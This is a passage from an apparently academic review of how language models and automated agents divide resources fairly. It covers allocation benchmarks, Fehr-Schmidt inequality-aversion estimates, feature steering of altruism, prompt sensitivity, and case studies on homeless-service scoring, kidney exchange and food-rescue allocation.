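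Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian tendency, putting the group's output ahead of equality. The models achieved more than random choice, and all of them were much less equal. But a competent utilitarian would have followed something like the rule that favours the most efficient recipients, and no model reached much more than half of that rule's efficiency. GPT-5-High was only slightly more efficient than the rule that gives each question to whoever has received the fewest, and it produced far more inequality.

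To keep the prompts short, the researchers let the allocator see only the three most recent rounds, which makes it hard to keep track of twelve recipients. Some of the inequality may therefore reflect poor management rather than a preference. The benchmark is stronger evidence that these models would divide work unequally under such conditions than that they value output over equality.

### Recipient, judge or allocator

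The two sets of results are compatible, because a recipient that insists on an envy-free bundle is protecting its own position, which doesn't show how equally it would treat others. Gemini 2.5 Pro took part in both tests. As a pirate, it accepted only one of 300 divisions that gave it its maximin share but less than a quarter of the total. As an allocator, it was more unequal than most. The contrast is therefore not due only to the use of different models in the two tests.

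The role probably matters, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because models acting as third parties sometimes object strongly to inequality. In *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025), five models judged how one player had divided 30 dollars with another. The judge could accept the division and collect 10 dollars, or pay part of that sum to wipe out the first player's earnings. If the split is 25 to 5 and punishment costs 1 dollar, punishing reduces the three players' total from 40 dollars to 14. A utilitarian would therefore not punish, but DeepSeek-V3 often punished unequal splits, and several other models punished at rates close to people's.

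That task presents the judge with an unequal split and a way to punish it, while the benchmark by Shi and colleagues gives the allocator a job to finish. The features a task draws attention to may matter as much as the model's role. Ability seems a less likely explanation when the problems are small. Han and colleagues cite Hosseini and Khanna's *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025), which treats models as third-party dividers, as evidence that models find envy-free divisions at least as well as people do. Han and colleagues also report that models give more weight than people do to total welfare and to leaving no mutual gains unrealized when they know the values of the items they allocate. This fits Horton's results, in which several models favored larger total payoffs.

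None of these studies isolated the effect of the role by giving one model the same treasure and the same values twice, once as a pirate who receives a share and once as a captain who divides the treasure among four pirates.

### Estimates of inequality aversion

Other researchers have fitted the Fehr-Schmidt function to models' choices. *LLM economicus?* (2024) used 56 versions of the ultimatum game and found higher betas and lower alphas than in people, meaning that the models gave away more than they needed to and were more willing to accept small shares. Llama 2 13B was an exception because it refused every offer, which made its alpha too large to plot.

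*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.454 and a beta of 0.542 for one of Google's Gemma models. The paper treats this as a reversal of the human pattern because it takes alpha to be generally larger than beta in humans. That comparison is doubtful, since Gemma's alpha is almost the same as the human average that Nunnari and Pozzi calculated, and alpha exceeded beta in fewer than half of their pairs of human estimates. The alpha also conflicts with the paper's statement that the model accepts any positive offer. A responder with an alpha of 0.454 refuses any offer below 24 per cent of the sum, and a responder who accepts 1 dollar out of 10 cannot have an alpha above 0.125.

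A high beta does not even have to mean a dislike of inequality. When a person with payoff X is ahead of someone with payoff Y, the Fehr-Schmidt utility is

X − β(X − Y) = (1 − β)X + βY

When the person is ahead, a beta of 0.5 puts equal weight on both payoffs. When the person is behind, the utility is (1 + α)X − αY, which gives equal weights if alpha is −0.5. A model that maximized only the total payoff would therefore appear to have strong guilt and no envy, although it was indifferent to how the total was divided.

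Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, separate these motives. Their utility function is, apart from a constant scale,

U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + vE

Here m is the weight on money, a is the part of that weight that goes to the other player's money, q is the weight on inequality, and v is the weight on an environmental outcome E. The absolute values of m, q and v add up to 1. A negative q means the model's choices favor inequality.

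They also allow for mistakes. Suppose a model can either take 7 dollars and leave 1 for the other player, or give each player 6 dollars, and it picks the even split in 10 per cent of runs. It may care slightly about the other player, or it may answer at random in 20 per cent of runs and pick the even split in half of those. Telling these explanations apart requires many choice problems with different payoffs, because random answers don't depend on the payoffs. Abels and colleagues estimated the preferences together with several such sources of error, including a failure to plan ahead and a habit of repeating the last move.

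One study tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B on fifteen standard choice tests of the kind economists use to measure preferences, and in three games where the model and a scripted partner shared costs or a common resource for up to five rounds. In the standard tests, with no instructions about what to value, all three models put about equal weight on their own money and the other player's. In the games, they put almost all of that weight on their own. The weight they put on inequality was close to zero in both the tests and the games.

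The standard tests also predicted the models' play poorly. Models earned more for themselves in the games than their test answers implied, even in the final round, when they had no later rounds to plan for. This is a problem for the usual way of measuring a model's fairness. Abels and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Cook and colleagues, for example, as estimating inequity aversion from dictator-style choices. Such an estimate may be accurate for one-shot choices but still mislead someone who wants an agent to bargain.

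Models with a near-zero inequality weight may still take equality into account in some situations. The function uses the same weight whether the model is ahead or behind, so opposite reactions in the two positions could partly cancel. Equal weights on both payoffs also do not explain why models so often split a fixed sum evenly, since every division has the same total.

### Internal features behind giving

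The even split is a strong default in at least one model. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, play dictator games with 100 units of money. It gave away 46 per cent on average, compared with 28 per cent for people. The average rose only to 49 per cent when the prompt described the model as generous, and fell to 22 per cent when it described the model as selfish.

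The researchers then compared the model's internal activity under the generous and selfish prompts. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once, and selected the 2,048 features most closely associated with the difference. To test whether these features affected giving, they kept the generous prompt but replaced the features' values with those from the selfish prompt. Changing 328 of them, a group that was more active in tasks requiring step-by-step reasoning, reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points. Changing a similar number of features chosen at random from the rest of the set reduced it by 0.6 points.

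Zhang and colleagues also combined the differences into a single adjustment that they could add to the model's activity under a neutral prompt. The adjustment worked in games they had not used to find it. In a trust game, where an investor decides how much to hand over to another player, the average investment was 16 per cent without the adjustment, 43 per cent with it and 3 per cent with its opposite. The adjustment hardly changed the model's answers to three arithmetic puzzles, so it does not simply make the model write larger numbers.

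The experiment shows that these features influence the model's choices, which counting its answers could not show. It is less certain that "altruism" is the right name for them. The adjustment moved dictators' gifts towards an even split, but it also raised the smallest offer the model would accept in an ultimatum game. An altruist has no obvious reason to refuse more offers, since a refusal costs both players money. A rule of equal sharing would explain both effects. The method also picks up anything that distinguishes a prompt that says "generous" from one that says "selfish", which may include the model's representation of the role it was given.

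### How much presentation matters

A stable preference should not depend on the order of the options. Buchanan and Foster found that moving an investment to another position in the menu could change the score a model gave it. Adding a third investment that was plainly worse than one of the original two could also change how strongly the model preferred one of those two. The models' rankings were still mostly consistent, so these effects changed decisions mainly when two options were nearly tied. If the same holds for fairness, which would need a separate test, reordering the options might change a model's choice between 5/5 and 6/4 but not its choice between 5/5 and 8/2.

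Han and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on fairness judgements. Changing the information shown affected models much more than people, and the direction of the effect varied between models. People accepted 80 per cent of a set of shares when they saw only their own bundle and 86 per cent when they saw everyone's. Acceptance rose from 4 to 43 per cent for Gemma 3 27B but fell from 33 to 19 per cent for GPT-5.6-Terra. Models also judged fewer divisions favourably when asked whether they were "fair" instead of "acceptable", or when asked about the whole allocation instead of their own share. The advanced reasoning models reacted less to the change from "acceptable" to "fair".

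Han and colleagues also varied the story and the character given to the model. They conclude that the general pattern is robust and the ranking of the standards mostly so. Individual acceptance rates could still change a lot. Phi-4-14B accepted every share that met the fair-share guarantee when it played a pirate with treasure, but only 27 per cent when it played a refugee with relief supplies. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a share worth at least half of the total in 37 per cent of cases, instead of all of them, when it was told that it was a generous person. This is sensible for a generous person, but it means a sentence about character can outweigh the tendencies the researchers set out to measure.

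Models follow instructions most closely when the instructions are extreme. When Abels and colleagues told models to care only about reducing inequality or only about increasing it, the estimated weights in the games were 0.98 and −0.99, almost exactly as intended. When the instructions implied a weight of −0.5, the estimate was −0.27. Instructions that implied weights of one third and one half on money produced nearly identical estimates, 0.47 and 0.48. A principal who wants an agent to give equality moderate weight therefore has little control over how much weight the agent gives it.

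Pressure and mood can also change a model's decisions. Shi and colleagues report that allocators divided less equally when the researchers limited the length of their output, and more equally but less efficiently when the prompt contained threats or temptations. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that models chose more consistently when they reasoned before answering, but that a prompt telling a reasoning model to feel fear made it refuse nearly every gamble. These gambles, like Buchanan and Foster's investments, measure attitudes to risk. More reasoning did not bring models closer to people's views of fairness in Han's study, where advanced reasoning models agreed with people less often than Phi-4-14B did.

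A language model's choices in one game predicted its choices in another better than the standard tests did. When Abels and colleagues fitted their model to one game and applied it unchanged to another, it usually predicted choices at least as accurately as assuming that the language model followed its instructions perfectly. However, each game was described in only one way, and the language model was always told its partner's strategy. An agent that bargains with strangers must instead guess what they will accept, and a wrong guess can look exactly like selfishness or generosity.

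## Where the economic models stop fitting automated decisions

An agent built on exact knowledge of how people divide money and which offers they refuse would predict people well. Its designer would still have to decide whether the agent should divide as people do, whose payoff it should count, over what period it should compare people's shares, and who has the authority to define need.

### What people do and what an agent should do

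Kim and colleagues object that facts about how people behave cannot by themselves establish how anyone should behave. This objection applies to any agent that learns by imitation. For example, a model fitted to the dictators' choices in Konow's experiment would learn to take more than a fair share.

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, add that people often show racial and gender biases that they themselves reject and would want an artificial agent to avoid. Their partial remedy is to give the system only the features that most people consider relevant, though they admit that subtler biases can survive this. Suppose the managers in the earlier example give women bonuses 50 dollars smaller than men's for the same hours, and a designer deletes sex from the records. The firm employs equal numbers of women and men,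 and 80 per cent of the women but 10 per cent of the men have taken parental leave. A model given only the leave records will predict bonuses about 35 dollars smaller for people who took leave than for those who did not, because most of those who took it are women.

The best reply is that an agent that serves people must at least meet their expectations. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit et al., 2019) mentions software for scheduling school start times in Boston. Its developers tried to reduce racial disparities but neglected other things that mattered to the people affected. The community objected and the city did not adopt the software, so it did not reduce any disparities.

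Expectations can also create claims. If the manager has always divided bonuses by the hour, Mara may have worked her 30 hours because of that. Switching to an equal split afterwards would cost her 150 dollars and come close to breaking a promise. But her claim comes from having relied on the rule, whether or not hourly pay is the best one, so the manager could announce a different rule before the next job.

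The reply gives a designer good reason to find out what people expect and to warn them before changing it, but little more. It does not help when people expect different things, as the Norwegian and American judges did, or when someone expects little because they have never been able to refuse. Expectations also do not entitle a man to earn more than a woman for the same hours, even if he has come to rely on the extra pay.

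### An agent with no payoff of its own

The first term in the Fehr-Schmidt function is a person's own monetary payoff, but a program has no money of its own. A designer who gives a program this function must therefore use the program's reward as the payoff, use the principal's money instead, or remove the term.

The agent's reward is a number that the designer chooses to steer training, and doubling it makes nobody richer. Comparing rewards makes sense when every player is an agent with a reward on the same scale, as in the games of Hughes and colleagues, but not when one side's payoff is in reward points and the other's is in dollars. Suppose an agent that negotiates for a client gets 1 point for each deal. With an alpha of 0.6, a deal that gives the other side $50 has a utility of 1 − 0.6 × 49 = −28.4, so the agent refuses it. It would refuse any deal that gave the other side more than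 $2.67, no matter how much the client gained.

An agent that divides money among strangers fails in a different way, because it has no reason to prefer an equal split. Suppose it gets 100 points for dividing 100 dollars between two people, and its beta is 0.3. Every split, whether 50/50 or 90/10, then has a utility of 100 − 0.15 × 100 = 85, because moving a dollar from one person to the other widens one gap with the agent and narrows the other by the same amount.

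Measuring the agent's payoff by the principal's money works better for negotiation. Suppose a client would sell a car for 4,000 dollars or more, and the buyer would pay up to 5,000. At a price of 4,900 dollars, the client gains 900 and the buyer gains 100. With a beta of 0.6, the agent's utility is 900 − 0.6 × 800 = 420, compared with 500 at a price of 4,500. The agent therefore settles for 4,500, and the client receives 400 dollars less. That is right if the beta describes the client's own wishes, but if the designer chose it, the client loses money because of the designer's idea of fairness.

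Alpha can cost the client money too. If the buyer will pay no more than 4,200 dollars, the client gains 200 and the buyer gains 800. With an alpha of 0.6, the utility is −160, so the agent refuses and the client forgoes 200 dollars. A refusal could bring a better offer later, but even a selfish client would want the agent to refuse for that reason.

Using the principal's payoff in the utility function gives an absurd result when an agent divides money among strangers. The manager who has to divide 600 dollars between Mara and Joel receives none of it, so the manager's own payoff is 0. With an alpha of 0.6, every full division has a utility of −0.3 × 600 = −180, while paying nobody has a utility of 0, so the agent would withhold the bonus.

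If the designer removes the own payoff, the penalties disappear as well, because each of them compares someone else's money with it. The designer then needs a different function, such as

W = (x₁ + x₂) − c × |x₁ − x₂|

where *c* is the weight on the gap between the two people. In the car sale, the gains add up to 1,000 dollars at any price the two would accept, so this function selects 4,500 for any positive *c*. The agent does as much for the buyer as for its client. That suits a mediator whom both sides have hired, but not a representative.

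This kind of function is better suited to dividing among strangers, but we cannot infer *c* from estimates of alpha and beta in games, because those measure how much of their own money people will give up, and *c* measures how an outsider weighs one stranger against another. If the choice is between 300 dollars each and a split of 500 and 200, the function scores the equal split higher only when *c* is above one third. Decisions by outside judges, such as those Almås and colleagues collected, are better evidence for choosing *c*.

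The Fehr-Schmidt function could instead describe the recipients, with the agent adding up their utilities, including how much each person minds the gap. For two people with the same weights, the sum equals W with *c* = α + β, or about 0.80 at the averages that Nunnari and Pozzi report. This is a coherent use of the estimates, but it favours people who resent being behind. Suppose Mara has an alpha of 4, Joel has an alpha of 0, and both have a beta of 0. Giving Mara 500 dollars and Joel 200 scores 700, while giving Joel 500 and Mara 200 scores 700 − 4 × 300 = −500. Mara gets the larger share because she would mind the smaller one more, even if Joel needs the money or did more of the work.

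In *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams*, Chang, Baraka and colleagues (2025) built an agent that assigns cookie-decorating tasks to two people in a virtual bakery and receives no share itself. Their first measure of fairness compared how well the tasks suited each person's abilities and preferences. The formula adds the gap in ability to the gap in preference before taking the absolute value, so the two gaps can cancel out. If one person's tasks suit her abilities better by 0.4 and the other's suit his preferences better by 0.4, the division scores as perfectly fair. A test with six participants suggested that the measure did not match what team members considered fair. Chang and colleagues replaced it with a measure based on equity and tested that on seven people, who seemed to prefer it. The samples are too small to establish either result, but the work illustrates that designers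 still have to decide what an agent should equalise when it has no payoff of its own.

### A small advantage repeated every day

Suppose a shop offers one extra shift each day that cannot be split, and Mara and Joel both want it. Based on seniority, Mara's claim is 51 points and Joel's is 49. Giving the shift to the person with the larger claim is defensible on any single day. But if the shop does this every day, after 100 days Mara has had 100 shifts and Joel none, although their claims are almost equal.

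One alternative is a daily lottery in which Mara's chance of winning is 51 per cent. Another is a running account, which works as follows:

1. Each morning, the manager credits Mara with 0.51 of a shift and Joel with 0.49.
2. The person with the larger balance gets the shift.
3. The manager deducts 1 from that person's balance.

On the first day Mara gets the shift and her balance falls to −0.49, while Joel's is 0.49. On the second day the new credits bring the balances to 0.02 and 0.98, so Joel gets that day's shift. The two balances always add up to 1 before the shift is assigned, so the larger is at least one half. So neither person can end a day more than half a shift from their exact share.

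| Rule | Mara's shifts after 100 days | Joel's shifts after 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Larger claim wins | 100 | 0 |
| Daily lottery | Usually 41 to 61 | Usually 39 to 59 |
| Running account | 51 | 49 |

The lottery needs no records, but its results can be very uneven over a short period. Over ten days, there is an 11 per cent chance that one person gets at least eight shifts. The running account avoids this, but it needs accurate records and people who keep coming back. A hospital cannot make up for denying a patient a kidney today by giving them two next year, but a lottery at least gives the patient a chance. If one claim is 99 and the other is 1, however, even a small chance for the weaker claim may be hard to justify, so a lottery is most attractive when the claims are close.

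An economist could reply that the rule for the shifts was sound and the manager applied it to too short a period. The proportional rule gives 51 and 49 when applied to all 100 shifts together. This answers the objection to the rule, but the designer still has to choose the period and the set of decisions to combine. Suppose 100 shops use the same program and the same scores, and each has one shift to fill on the same day. Joel loses at all of them, and no shop could detect the pattern from its own records.

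A similar pattern developed at 412 Food Rescue, a charity that sends surplus food from shops to other non-profits. Lee and colleagues report that 20 per cent of the recipients received 70 per cent of the donations, because staff often decided by convenience. Donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so sending each donation to the nearest recipient saves driving but gradually directs food away from poorer neighbourhoods.

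### Official scores of need

Mara's and Joel's seniority is easy to look up, but public services often have to allocate scarce help by need, which is much harder to measure, and the law may restrict how they do it. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) studies homeless services in St. Louis, where federal policy requires providers to consider each household's vulnerability. Staff there use questionnaires that turn answers about health, housing history and similar matters into a score. More than a thousand North American communities have used the main questionnaire, the VI-SPDAT, although researchers have criticised it for bias against some groups and for oversimplifying people's needs.

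The team gave 1,584 completed assessments from St. Louis to two small language models, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B. The models ran on the team's own computers to keep the data confidential. They saw a random 40 per cent of the possible pairs and chose which household in each should have priority for transitional housing, a longer and more intensive form of help than a shelter. The researchers combined these choices into a ranking and then repeated the whole procedure. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship:

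| Households | Llama, two runs | DeepSeek, two runs | Models and VI-SPDAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 | −0.19 to 0.12 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 | −0.20 to 0.22 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.16 to 0.06 |

A household's place in the queue therefore depended heavily on which run produced the ranking. The rankings also predicted caseworkers' decisions poorly. When one single adult later received intensive housing and another did not, the VI-SPDAT had ranked the first higher about 69 per cent of the time. Llama did so about 62 per cent of the time and DeepSeek 52 per cent, where guessing would give 50. For families and young people, neither the official scores nor the models did much better than guessing, partly because housing also depends on what is available at the time.

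The prompt described need and limited resources but did not tell the models to put the most vulnerable first, so some disagreement with the official scores is unsurprising. The variation between runs is more worrying, though larger or newer models may be more consistent.

Pokharel and colleagues also gave eight mostly larger models ten pairs of households whose data were already public. When the models saw only each household's predicted risk of becoming homeless again, seven favoured the lower-risk household. This conflicts with the priority the community had adopted, although it can be a reasonable principle, and medical triage often gives priority to the patients who would gain most. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge the flaws in the official scores but point out that a political process led to their use. A language model has no comparable authority to replace them.

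Economists can reply that their rules take claims as given, so officials could decide what counts as need and a rule could then divide the help. This is sensible when the official measure of need is reliable, but less helpful when caseworkers have reasons to depart from it. In an earlier study, Pokharel and colleagues found that caseworkers sometimes gave intensive help to less vulnerable households that stood to gain more from it. A rule based only on the official measure cannot be used to tell whether those decisions were mistakes or improvements.

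### Fairness between groups and between claimants

The law also restricts how decisions may affect groups. The UK's Equality Act 2010, for example, prohibits discrimination on grounds such as age, race, disability and sex. La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Using Protected Attributes to Consider Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, adapt three criteria from research on bias in machine learning:

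- Demographic parity requires the same expected outcome for people with and without a protected characteristic.
- Conditional statistical parity requires this only among people who share a legitimate factor, such as a certain level of need.
- Counterfactual fairness requires that a person's expected outcome would be the same if only the protected characteristic were different.

These criteria differ from envy-freeness and rules for dividing claims, which compare individuals' shares. Suppose a city has four flats and eight applicants, with need scores of 9, 8, 7 and 3 in group A and 6, 5, 4 and 2 in group B.

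| Scores of those who get a flat | Group A housed | Group B housed | Applicants who lose out to someone with a lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 8, 7 (A) and 6 (B) | 75% | 25% | None |
| 9, 8 (A) and 6, 5 (B) | 50% | 50% | The applicant with 7 |
| 7, 3 (A) and 4, 2 (B) | 50% | 50% | The applicants with 9, 8, 6 and 5 |

The last allocation houses the two groups at equal rates but turns away most of the neediest applicants. The first treats applicants consistently by score but houses the groups at very unequal rates. Whether it satisfies conditional parity depends on where officials set the threshold. If the legitimate factor is a score of at least 6, everyone in both groups who meets it gets a flat. If the threshold is 5, the city houses all three qualifying applicants in group A but only one of two in group B.

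The table uses demographic parity in its usual sense, which compares the overall rates of two groups. The formal definition by La Malfa and colleagues compares only members who are alike in every respect except their group. If those respects include need, all three allocations meet the formal definition, because nobody in group A has the same need score as anyone in group B.

Unequal rates can still reveal a problem that comparing individual scores would miss. Suppose the questionnaire understates every group B applicant's need by 3 points, so their true scores are 9, 8, 7 and 5. The second allocation then houses the four neediest people, while the first gives a flat to someone with a score of 7 instead of someone with 8. However, the rates are informative only over many decisions. When a hospital has one kidney and two patients from different groups, one group's rate is always 100 per cent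 and the other's is 0.

### Asking the public whom to save

If behaviour is a poor guide and officials disagree about need, designers could ask people directly how much each feature should count. Freedman and colleagues tried this for kidney exchange, in which patients swap donors because their own willing donors are medically incompatible with them. An algorithm searches for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and several sets often tie. For example, two patients might each be able to swap with the same third patient, but the algorithm can choose only one of the two.

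The researchers first asked 100 Americans recruited online which patient features a policy should and should not consider. The most popular were age, health-related behaviour and general health. The instructions had given age as an example, which probably made it more popular. Another 289 people then compared eight imaginary patients in all 28 possible pairs. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk little or heavily before their diagnosis, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission.

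A standard statistical model, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each patient a score *p* so that the probability of choosing patient *i* over patient *j* is

P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

The healthy 30-year-old who drank little had a score of 1, and the otherwise identical patient with cancer in remission had 0.236, so the model predicts that 1/1.236, or 81 per cent, of people would choose the first. The scores reflect how many people would choose each patient, so they don't show that saving the first is four times as important. If everyone thought one patient only slightly more deserving, nearly all would choose that patient and the scores would be very far apart. Freedman and colleagues therefore used the scores only to choose between sets with the same number of transplants.

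Even as tie-breakers, the scores had a large effect on who found a match. In simulations of five years of exchanges, about 62 per cent of patients found a match with or without the scores, but with the scores, patients of the highest-scoring type found one nearly twice as often as those of the lowest-scoring type. Most of the difference was among pairs whose blood types made them hard to match. When the researchers replaced the scores with nearly equal ones in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, the results hardly changed, because a patient with 0.998 still loses every tie to one with 0.999, just as Joel, with 49 points, lost every shift.

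Freedman and colleagues present this as a demonstration and advise against using their weights in a real exchange, which would need medical experts, patients, donors and hospital staff to take part. Later research raises further doubts about whether such surveys capture people's views. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked 112 people the same questions about kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. People almost always gave the same answer in easy cases, but in controversial ones they departed from their own usual answer 10 to 18 per cent of the time on average. Someone answering at random would do so about 40 per cent of the time, so people did have views, but one session can misstate them. Such errors matter more for a model of one person than for an average of 289 people, in which random changes partly cancel out.

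Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 people about similar choices. Half of them used thresholds or other rules that a constant weight per unit cannot represent, a problem that repeating the questions would not solve. Some counted time on the waiting list only from about the fifth year, having heard that patients on dialysis live for 5 to 10 years on average. With a constant weight, the difference between one and four years would count, although these people would ignore it.

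People can also make the same choice for different reasons. Some participants considered past drinking or smoking because it might predict how well a patient would look after a new kidney, and others because they held the patient responsible for the illness. Recovery from an addiction weakens the first reason but may not weaken the second. A weight fitted to people's choices cannot show which reason they had. Of the 20 participants, 13 thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, and 17 wanted it used cautiously with substantial human oversight.

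### Voting on where food should go

*WeBuildAI* (2019) describes how 412 Food Rescue's staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors, rather than the general public, helped to design an algorithm that recommends where each donation should go. They had to weigh the distance a volunteer would drive against factors such as local poverty and the time since an organisation last received food. Each participant compared pairs of possible recipients, and a program learned weights from these answers. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, and later chose whether that rule or the learned model represented them better.

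For every donation, each person's model ranks all the possible recipients, and the algorithm combines the rankings by the Borda rule. With *m* options, a first place earns *m* − 1 points, a second place earns *m* − 2, and so on. The participants did not want every group to have the same influence. On average, they gave 46 per cent of the votes to the charity's staff, 24 to recipient organisations, 19 to volunteers and 11 to donors. Here is an invented example with three possible recipients:

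| Group | Votes | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | Shelter | Pantry | Youth club |
| Recipients | 24 | Youth club | Pantry | Shelter |
| Volunteers | 19 | Pantry | Youth club | Shelter |
| Donors | 11 | Pantry | Shelter | Youth club |

The pantry wins with 46 + 24 + 38 + 22 = 130 points, ahead of the shelter with 103 and the youth club with 67. The staff prefer the shelter and have almost half of the votes, but the rule favours options that most groups find reasonable. In the real system, the twelve best-scoring organisations often included no group's first choice. A staff member sees these twelve, with an explanation, and makes the final decision.

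When Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on past donations, it distributed food more equitably than the staff had, without hurting efficiency. Participants generally considered the algorithm fair because several groups had helped to build it. One volunteer agreed but trusted the charity less afterwards, because she saw that its staff gave little weight to poverty and poor access to food, the factors that mattered most to her.

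People's answers depended on how they were asked. One member of staff favoured poorer areas when she wrote explicit rules, but focused on travel time when she compared pairs of organisations. She chose the model based on her comparisons because it was closer to what mattered in practice. The director of a shelter and food pantry wanted the algorithm to follow his own rule instead, because he thought principles should determine policy, even though the learned model predicted his answers with 90 per cent accuracy and his rule with only 76 per cent.

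The participants were also a narrow group. Only 15 of the original 23 completed every session. All but one were white, and nearly all who answered a question about education had a degree. The people who eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues explain that they knew little about how the service worked and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff from the recipient organisations represented their interests. Those staff may know their clients well, but they also have to store and hand out the food, so their priorities can differ. The participants also decided how many votes each group should have, so the people who eat the food had no say in that.
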